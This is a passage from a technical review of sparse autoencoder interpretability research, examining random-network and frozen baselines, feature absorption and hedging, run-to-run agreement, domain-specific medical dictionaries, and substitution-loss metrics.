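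Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Simon and Zou found that features from a protein model with shuffled weights matched single amino acids but no Swiss-Prot concepts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) retrained autoencoders from different random starts and counted the features that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About half did so in a typical autoencoder on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On a randomly initialized GPT-2 that share collapsed, though the automated descriptions could still score highly. This suggests that random networks don't simply pass on a fixed set of features. The runs may have differed because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had 16,384 features, so each run could have selected or grouped the tokens differently. Reappearance is therefore better evidence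 than a good description that a feature reflects the model's training, although many features fail to reappear even in trained models.

The overlap between trained and random networks also depends on the method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reads features directly from a model's raw activation dimensions, without an autoencoder. Its scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained versions (0.5 is chance). None of 175 candidate features reached the cutoff of 0.75 in the untrained Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 did in the untrained Mistral model. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarity between input embeddings, which the random weights preserve.

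### Synthetic data with known features

Comparison with an untrained network shows what training the model contributes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training the autoencoder, starting with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs on this data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns a series of nested dictionaries. Each had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones per data point, matching how the data was built.

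When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction BatchTopK learned (cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one).

The wrong directions can reconstruct the data so well because 3,200 directions fill a space of 100 dimensions quite densely. For any data point, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Choosing 20 directions in turn, each to fit what the previous ones left over, can rebuild most of the point without using any of the directions that produced it.

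Korznikov and colleagues then made the frequencies more realistic, with the most common directions appearing in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Much of the gap between variance explained and directions recovered arises because, at these settings, the most common 9% of directions produce nearly 60% of all activations. An autoencoder can therefore explain over half the variance without recovering the rest. In a medical or biological model, the missed directions could include those for rare diseases and small protein families.

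The directions in this test occur independently of one another, whereas real concepts are correlated. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. The test's ratio of 32 directions per dimension matches the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on real models, but those models have thousands of dimensions, so random directions overlap much less, which could make recovery easier. Still, the experiment shows that a sparse autoencoder can explain around 70% of the variance while missing nearly every true feature.

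### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. All of them read the same trained model, in most experiments layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a dictionary of 73,728 features. There were three handicaps:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction and only the encoder learns when to fire.
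- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They scored each autoencoder on explained variance, automated interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing tests how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment or profession, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps feature values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change the country the model names without changing other facts. The table gives results for BatchTopK with about 160 active features per token.

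| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the main automated interpretation result, the frozen baselines scored 0.87 and the fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders and that current scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

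"Match" slightly overstates the result, because the headline figures take the best baseline for each score. The 0.69 in sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at causal editing, and the 0.73 in causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. No single baseline in the table matches full training on every score. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. These comparisons used three training runs per setting, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B.

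Some of the ties between frozen and trained autoencoders are also uninformative. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first part, 1 on the second, and 0.5 overall. Every autoencoder scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma, and between 0.48 and 0.53 on Llama. These scores may be close because none of the autoencoders edits much.

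The most serious objection is that a partly frozen autoencoder can still learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary concept's direction has a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any soft-frozen feature. That is true if "within reach" means that the feature can line up with the concept exactly. But suppose that a feature's starting direction s is at right angles to the concept's direction t, as is roughly the case for almost any random pair in 2,304 dimensions. Training can move the feature to

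d = 0.8s + 0.6t

This vector has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, so it satisfies the rule. Its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6. Every feature can move this far towards any concept.

When the rule was tightened to require a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the random starting direction, a feature could still reach 0.31 with a concept at right angles to that start. Explained variance was then 0.69 and the editing score 0.68, compared with 0.43 and 0.56 when the same kind of random directions could not move at all. Even a small amount of movement improved both scores considerably, so the soft-frozen results are weak evidence that learning the directions is unnecessary.

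The encoder is also trained in both decoder baselines. Automated interpretation and sparse probing scores depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so it isn't surprising that they dropped little. The frozen-encoder baseline is a fairer test for these scores, and the drop was larger there, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7 in automated interpretation. Some features still scored well even though random weights determined what they respond to, which is a reason to be cautious about high scores. But the features were computed from a *trained* model's activations, where related texts may already lie close together, so the result doesn't show whether the model has learned anything.

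Even with these objections, a score still has to be compared with a baseline. Learned directions get a probing score of 0.72, but random ones get 0.69, so the 0.72 alone is not strong evidence for the learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and they recommend reporting all three baselines for every score when evaluating a new design.

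### Knockoffs

Comparison with a frozen baseline tests a whole dictionary at once. A statistical method called knockoffs can instead test many variables one by one while limiting the share of false discoveries. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used it to look for features, in an autoencoder on the smallest Pythia model, that carry information about whether a movie review is positive or negative.

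The method makes a fake copy of every feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another, and with the other real features, as the originals have, but a random procedure generates them without looking at the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from real features and copies together. Each feature gets a score W, the absolute size of its weight in the classifier minus that of its copy. If a feature adds nothing about sentiment, it is interchangeable with its copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with very negative scores therefore estimates how many useless ones have equally large positive scores by luck. For a limit of 10% false discoveries, the method picks the smallest cutoff t for which

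(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features on 4,096 sentences from reviews. The calculated cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features passed it. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. The comparison accounts for correlations among features, which simple corrections for multiple testing can handle badly.

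Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of these features carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not how many real ones it misses. It can also reject a feature because another already carries the same information. The 10% limit on false discoveries is an average over repeated use, so the share among these particular 129 could be higher.

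The guarantee depends on the copies matching the real features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve that allows negative values and almost never gives exactly zero. Autoencoder features are never negative and are usually zero, although the ones tested here were more active than most, so the 10% figure is an approximation of unknown quality.

Knockoffs guard against chance matches, which come from the method, but even perfect knockoffs can't show whether a feature comes from the data or the model. An untrained network can have a feature for the word "awful", which predicts negative reviews and could well pass the knockoff test. Knockoffs also don't show that the model uses a feature, and Enkhbayar notes that the selected features are associated with the labels and not necessarily causes of anything.

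### Sparse baselines for a model of disease histories

It is especially easy to mistake patterns in the data for the model's knowledge when the data are medical records. The tokens in a model of disease histories are diagnoses, so a feature that fires on only one token already looks like medical knowledge. This is less of a risk in a protein model, where the tokens are amino acids and a feature that fires on only one of them can't be mistaken for a binding site.

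In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to fill in missing diagnoses from the histories of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. Autoencoders on its two layers gave 7,712 live features and explained over 99.7% of the variance. Of the 7,167 features with enough activations to analyse, the largest group, 2,037 features, were simple indicators of an event such as a diagnosis.

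The autoencoder was compared with four other ways of getting a sparse code from the same activations. Two set small values to zero, one in the activation's own coordinates and the other in its principal components (the directions of greatest variation). The other two kept the largest values, one along random directions and the other along a dictionary learned by another method. For each unit in each code, a search looked for a short rule that predicts when the unit fires, such as "reflux in a patient who also has gastritis". The rule score is a form of Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the timing and demographics of a unit's activations depart from what would be expected given its diagnoses.

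| Sparse code | Active units per position | Variance left unexplained | Median rule score | Median departure in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 18.3 | 0.2% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Activation coordinates | 14.0 | 80.9% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Principal components | 14.1 | 78.6% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Random directions | 14.0 | 67.2% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Learned dictionary | 14.0 | 7.5% | 0.30 | 0.41 |

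The comparison favors the autoencoder because it has about 30% more active units than the four alternatives, which makes reconstruction easier. Antal and colleagues had matched the alternatives to an earlier version of the autoencoder and kept those settings after retraining one of its two layers. The extra units can't explain the gap between the autoencoder and random directions, though. Fourteen random directions explain 33% of the variance, or 2.3% each, and four more at that rate would bring the total to only about 43%. The learned dictionary explains 92.5% with 14 units, and it's unknown how close it would come to the autoencoder with 18. Antal and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that the autoencoder is better at equal sparsity.

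The other columns show the risk of relying on one kind of evidence. Plain coordinates have better rules than the autoencoder's features, and random directions show stronger links to age and timing. Anyone who looked only for striking clinical patterns would have preferred the random code. The rule scores also depend on how the calculation weights strong activations. With the raw activation values as weights, random directions scored 0.58 and the autoencoder 0.73, a much smaller gap than in the table.

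A further baseline in the study deals with the data directly. Every diagnosis brings its own typical ages, dates and accompanying illnesses, and a feature that fires on the diagnosis inherits them all. Antal and colleagues therefore calculated how often a context should accompany a feature if the feature responded to nothing but diagnoses:

expected share = Σ (share of the feature's activation on diagnosis t) × (share of t's cases with that context)

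One feature has 98.6% of its activation on reflux. Based only on the diagnoses the feature activates on, gastritis would be expected to accompany 31.2% of that activation, but it accompanies 99.6%, so the feature evidently picks out reflux patients who also have gastritis. Another feature has 99.9% of its activation on psoriasis, and patients in whom it is active tend to carry variants near a gene linked to psoriasis, although the model never saw genetic data. People with psoriasis tend to carry those variants anyway, and the study doesn't establish that the feature distinguishes a genetic subgroup among them.

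All these baselines use the same trained transformer, so none of them shows what its training contributed. This matters for one of the study's best-tested features, which fires on self-reported diagnoses dated 1 July, a date the researchers take to be a placeholder for a missing one. When they moved such diagnoses to 15 June, the feature stopped firing in every case, and when they moved others to 1 July, it fired in 90.6% of them. The pattern comes from how people filled in the records, not from any disease. It is unclear whether the transformer had to learn this pattern, since the date is part of its input and an untrained copy might have a similar feature.

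## What a set of features leaves out

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but the Anthropic team found features for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recount in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. Claims that a model lacks some kind of knowledge, such as the claim that single-cell models know little about gene regulation, can rest on the same kind of search.

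Finding no feature for a concept does little to prove that the model hasn't learned it. As a rough example, suppose a model has learned 50 of 100 concepts, and a dictionary has features for 60% of those 50 and for none of the other 50. A search then finds no feature for 70 concepts, of which the model has learned 20, or 29%. If the dictionary covers only 10% of the learned concepts, the share is 45 out of 95, or 47%, which is close to the 50% we would expect without searching. Coverage depends on how common a concept is, which other concepts occur with it, and whether the model stores it along a single direction.

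### Rare concepts

A feature lowers the training loss only on inputs where its concept occurs. If the concept's direction is at right angles to everything else in the activation, the feature reduces the average squared error by the concept's frequency times its squared strength. A feature for a punctuation pattern with strength 1 on one token in a thousand reduces the error by 0.001. A feature for a rare disease with strength 5 on one token in a million reduces it by 0.000025, which is 40 times less, even though leaving out the disease causes 25 times more error on each token where it occurs. If the dictionary has one slot left, using it for the punctuation pattern lowers the loss more.

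The Anthropic team measured this effect for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features for the same chance. But a combination of other features can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

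In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether small dictionaries miss information or only describe it more coarsely. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Adding features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing some information altogether. This fits the results on synthetic data, where most autoencoders recovered little beyond the most common directions.

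### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a general feature may split into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, for features that detect a word's first letter. One dictionary had separate features for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", so a search for a single "starts with L" feature would find only one of them. Combining the two easily fixes this, and a probe that can use both features scores clearly better than a probe limited to one.

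Combinations of concepts are harder to find. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. This is sparser, but the dictionary has no feature for "blue". To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

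Absorption is more misleading than splitting because the general feature seems intact. One Gemma Scope feature fires on most tokens that start with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is s + t. A dictionary with separate features for s and t needs both, and pays a penalty of

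λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

If the second feature has the direction s + t instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself. That direction has length √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct "short" perfectly and have the same penalty for every other word with an S, so training favours the dictionary with the s + t feature. The general feature then has to stay off for "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain s twice.

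Chanin and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the model was using the first letter, which the autoencoder had encoded in the "short" feature rather than in a first-letter feature. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. The effect vanished when, before removing the feature, they took out the part of its direction that lay along a "starts with S" probe.

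"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. A medical dictionary could similarly have an "infection" feature that doesn't activate on pneumonia because pneumonia has its own feature. Anyone using the "infection" feature as a detector would miss the infections common enough to have their own features.

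### Hedging

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but more hedging, a fault that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named in *Feature Hedging*. When two concepts are correlated and the dictionary has room for only one, training mixes part of the second concept into the feature for the first.

Suppose that a disease occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with a complication in another 10%, and that the complication never occurs without the disease. Each has its own direction, at right angles to the other, and a strength of 1. If the dictionary's only feature points exactly along the disease, the average squared error is 0.10. The best direction is instead

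0.96 × disease + 0.29 × complication

which lowers the error to 0.07. The dictionary now has no feature for the complication, but it adds a trace of the complication to every reconstruction of the disease, including for patients who don't have it. Someone who labels the feature from its strongest inputs would probably call it the disease and not notice.

The researchers measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 features to a trained dictionary and continuing training. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, their directions should shift more along the new directions than along random ones. The shift was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer but never reached zero, even with 65,536. Since a language model almost certainly represents more concepts than any dictionary has features, hedging is probably the normal case.

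### Concepts that need more than one direction

Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle in a plane, and a dictionary has features for only January, May and September. The January and May directions add up to the March direction, so the dictionary can represent March by activating both features. The dictionary has no March feature, although the model represents March as well as it represents January.

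A second training run might produce features at March, July and November. If all months are equally common, the two dictionaries have exactly the same loss, because turning the circle by 60 degrees moves every month onto another month. But each feature is 60 degrees from the nearest features in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the two runs have no features in common by the usual matching threshold of 0.7.

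In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements like this for days, colours, temperatures and ages in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Moving an activation along the curve, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, smoothly changed its predictions, so the shape matters for the model's behaviour. The autoencoders usually spread a curve over many redundant features, although ideally a small group would cover it together. Some of these features are tuned to one stretch of the curve and others respond more broadly, and they may mean little when examined one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the curves from the features by looking for groups that fire together unusually often or unusually rarely.

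### How far training runs agree

If the choice among equally good dictionaries is partly arbitrary, a feature may be missing by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two runs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

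Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features trained on a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features, and two of about 131,000 trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. These unshared features had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, so a search of that second dictionary might well have found no feature for these citations.

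A dictionary's features settle as it is trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features strictly matched features from the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the larger run's at 5 million tokens, so a researcher who stopped training when reconstruction looked good would stop long before the features had settled.

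The features that vary between runs also seem to matter less to the model, at least on average. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared features that nearly always reappeared with those that almost never did. Masking the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than masking the stable ones, even when four times as many were masked. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run, as the two sets of month features do. These results are reassuring about the dictionary as a whole, but averages over thousands of features are weak evidence about any one of them, such as a feature for a rare disease.

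### The theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that a model can have one true set of features, called atoms, even though autoencoders keep finding different sets. The theory assumes that every activation is a weighted sum of at most K atoms, out of a much larger total, and that the activation determines which atoms are active. If the inputs combine the atoms in enough different ways, no other set of features can describe every activation exactly with fewer features active at a time. Any smaller set would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

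Their example is someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree without a sidewalk. Describing that tree takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been simpler.

Real dictionaries are smaller than the full set of atoms and reconstruct activations imperfectly. The recovery principle covers this case. It guarantees that a well-trained dictionary with m features recovers atom i if

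pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. C is a constant that doesn't depend on dictionary size. The guarantee also requires the right number of active features per input. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more atoms, starting with the most common.

The list of atoms guaranteed to be recovered can be short. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers about √(m/C) atoms. Even if C were 1, it would cover only 100 atoms for a dictionary of 10,000 features and 1,000 for a dictionary of a million. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than the guarantee covers.

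They tested three predictions on two embedding models, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, which is used for search and comparison.

1. Many features in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger sizes.
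2. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both. Pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 features shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components fitted to the same data shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%.
3. Large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. For word beginnings, places and biological species, average F1 scores at every level of the hierarchy were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

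The third prediction implies that a general feature lost to splitting should eventually come back. For example, if a dictionary has one slot for the concepts pet, dog and cat, the best feature is mostly "pet", with a little dog and cat mixed in. With two slots, the best features are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With three, each concept can have its own feature. Something similar happened to the feature for words starting with "a" in the dictionaries trained on Google's Gemini embedding model. For each beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the main "a" feature fired.

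| Features in the dictionary | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

However, the larger dictionaries could also use more features at once. The largest could use 128 per text, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones shown here. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so the limit on active features may cause more of the splitting than dictionary size does. Nobody knows the right limit for a real model, and raising it isn't a safe default, since Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features reduced the agreement between runs.

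The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose counted every feature in their large dictionaries, including rare ones that the recovery principle doesn't guarantee will be found. Different runs could find the same common atoms and still differ in the rest of their dictionaries. Consistent with this, the features that fired most often were the most widely shared, and agreement between runs fell as dictionaries grew. But this explanation doesn't account for the significant number of unshared features that fired more often than features found in every run.

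Curved concepts might account for some of them. The uniqueness theorem does not cover cases like the three features for months, whose directions add up to zero. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atoms can also produce curved shapes when their activations are correlated. If they are right, larger dictionaries should eventually converge on the same features for the months; otherwise, they could keep learning different ones.

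It is also unclear whether results on embedding models apply to a language model's internal layers. An embedding summarizes a finished text, while the residual stream also carries intermediate results that the model needs for predicting the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest studying residual streams next. The most useful test would be to train large dictionaries there with several random seeds and compare their agreement on common and rare features separately. The theory predicts close agreement on common features, extending to rarer ones as the dictionaries grow. If that held, the lack of a feature in a large, well-tuned dictionary would be good evidence that the model has no such atom if the concept is common, but still little evidence if it is rare.

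### Dictionaries trained on medical text

Researchers can train the autoencoder only on text from one domain, which makes the concepts they care about common in the training data, instead of building an enormous dictionary. The choice of text can determine whether a feature exists at all. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on chat data had features for refusing requests, while those trained on general pretraining text did not.

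In their own study, they trained JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, with dictionaries of 16,384 to about a million features. The training text was about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or about 50 million tokens. About 183,000 of the questions came from one collection of medical entrance exams.

The medical autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variance in Gemma's activations than the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders did, across the sparsity levels tested. They also preserved more of Gemma's ability to predict text when their reconstructions replaced the activations. A linear formula could predict less of their remaining error from the activation, which suggests that they missed fewer simple directions.

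The features looked more medical, too. Examples from the medical dictionaries include features for infectious mononucleosis, the femur, and hair cells in the ear, while those from Gemma Scope include features for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". The descriptions predicted activation about equally well in both sets, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 1.00 for the medical examples and 0.91 to 0.99 for the Gemma Scope ones, so the examples differ in subject rather than in how accurately they are described.

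Gemma was the same model in both cases, so the extra variance was already in its activations, and the general-purpose dictionaries had failed to capture it. This is direct evidence that something missing from a dictionary can still be present in the model.

It is less clear that the new features reveal Gemma's medical knowledge. An autoencoder fitted to medical questions should be better at rebuilding activations from such questions, whether or not Gemma has that knowledge. Some of the features could also be little more than word detectors. The examples for the study's "lapse feature" are "prolapse of the mitral valve" and "uterine prolapse". A "femur" feature, like a "Paris" feature, could appear even in an untrained copy of Gemma.

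A better test could use the mononucleosis feature. Its examples mention a positive Paul Bunnell test and heterophile antibodies, both signs of the disease, but they also contain the word "mononucleosis". Researchers could write cases that give the test results without naming the disease. If the feature fired on those cases in Gemma, and no feature did so in a copy with random weights, that would be evidence that Gemma had learned a medical association. Repeating the training on another kind of medical text, such as clinical notes, would help rule out features that depend on the wording of exam questions.

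The evidence from O'Neill and colleagues doesn't establish their further conclusion that a domain-specific dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when features are missing or mixed. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, 50 million tokens were far too few for most features to settle, although those experiments used web text. Training on medical text makes mentions of rare diseases more common, but it doesn't remove the sparsity penalty that causes absorption. Checking for absorption would require a medical version of the first-letter test, such as measuring whether an "infection" feature still fires on each infection that has its own feature.

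## How much of the model's behaviour the features preserve

A dictionary misses some concepts, and researchers use a substitution test to measure how much the model depends on what is missing. They run the model up to one layer, replace the activations there with the autoencoder's reconstructions, and then run the remaining layers. If the features preserve all the information those layers need, the predictions should barely change.

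The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Loss recovered puts the change on a scale:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_sub − L_orig) / (L_zero − L_orig)

L_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, L_sub is the loss with the reconstructions in place, and L_zero is the loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that outputs only zeros scores 0%.

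Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. If L_orig is 2.0, L_zero is 12.0 and L_sub is 2.2, loss recovered is 98%, but the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by 18%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that their 16-million-feature autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, yet the loss with the reconstructions in place matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They consider the comparison with training compute a more natural measure.

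The same caution applies to the 99.6% that Simon and Zou report for the first layer of their protein model. A high score, like good reconstruction, can appear long before the features stabilise. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, loss recovered was already 99.5% after 5 million training tokens and 99.7% after 500 million.

### Why high explained variance is not enough

Explained variance can be high because one direction dominates the activations. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that about 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, lies along a single direction. Their autoencoders reproduced that direction almost perfectly and left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Since that remainder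 is only about 0.11% of the total, the unexplained share overall is

0.33 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.0004

and the reported explained variance is 99.96%. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders without the dominant direction and added it back afterwards, substitution damaged the predictions of the affected models by up to 44% less.

The later layers are also more sensitive to some directions than to others. If e is a small reconstruction error and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, substitution changes the loss by roughly −g · e. A small error along g can therefore change the loss more than a larger one at right angles to it. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) notes that autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output as well as its activations generally have high reconstruction error but change the output little.

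A model's behaviour can change even when its loss doesn't. The autoencoder in *ScopeSAE* (2026) had nearly twice the reconstruction error of a TopK autoencoder, yet the model predicted the next token better with its reconstructions than without them. The paper attributes this to the reconstructions leaving out parts of the activation that don't help prediction. But the model's output also moved further from the original, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) more than four times as high as with TopK. For someone studying what the original model knows, even an improvement is a departure from its behaviour. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) therefore reports a second score that uses KL divergence in place of loss. Better predictions on some tokens can offset worse ones on others in the average loss, but KL divergence is never negative,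 so changes on different tokens can't cancel out.

### What the average hides

Suppose that medical text supplies 1% of the tokens in a test set. If substitution raises the loss on it by 1.0 and changes nothing else, the overall loss rises by

0.01 × 1.0 = 0.01

On the medical text, the typical probability of the correct token has dropped to 37% of its original value. If zeroing the layer would add 10 to the loss everywhere, loss recovered is 99.9% overall but 90% on the medical text. Averaging over the medical text can also mask a large rise in loss on a few tokens. If disease names are 1% of the medical tokens, a loss increase of 1.0 on those names alone adds 0.01 to the medical average and 0.0001 to the overall loss.

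Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured such gaps in Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained a general autoencoder on English educational web pages. For each of three domains, they then trained a second autoencoder on the general one's reconstruction errors. Each second autoencoder has 1,024 features, of which about five are active at a time. The table shows the results before and after adding its output to the general autoencoder's.

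| Test text | Explained variance, general dictionary | Explained variance with domain features | Loss, general dictionary | Loss with domain features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 2.464 | 2.279 |

On Russian text, the extra features lowered the loss by 2.66, which makes the correct token about 14 times as probable. On general web text, the same features did not change the loss (2.385) or the explained variance (0.719), so a researcher who tested only on general text could not have told the two versions apart. The poor result on Russian before the features were added was mainly due to this particular dictionary, since the same treatment lowered the loss on Russian by only 0.13 for a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B.

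Koriagin and colleagues don't give the unmodified model's loss in each domain, so readers can't calculate loss recovered from their figures. The raw loss also doesn't show in which domain the model's performance drops most. Chemistry has the lowest loss in the table despite poor reconstruction, presumably because chemistry text is easier to predict.

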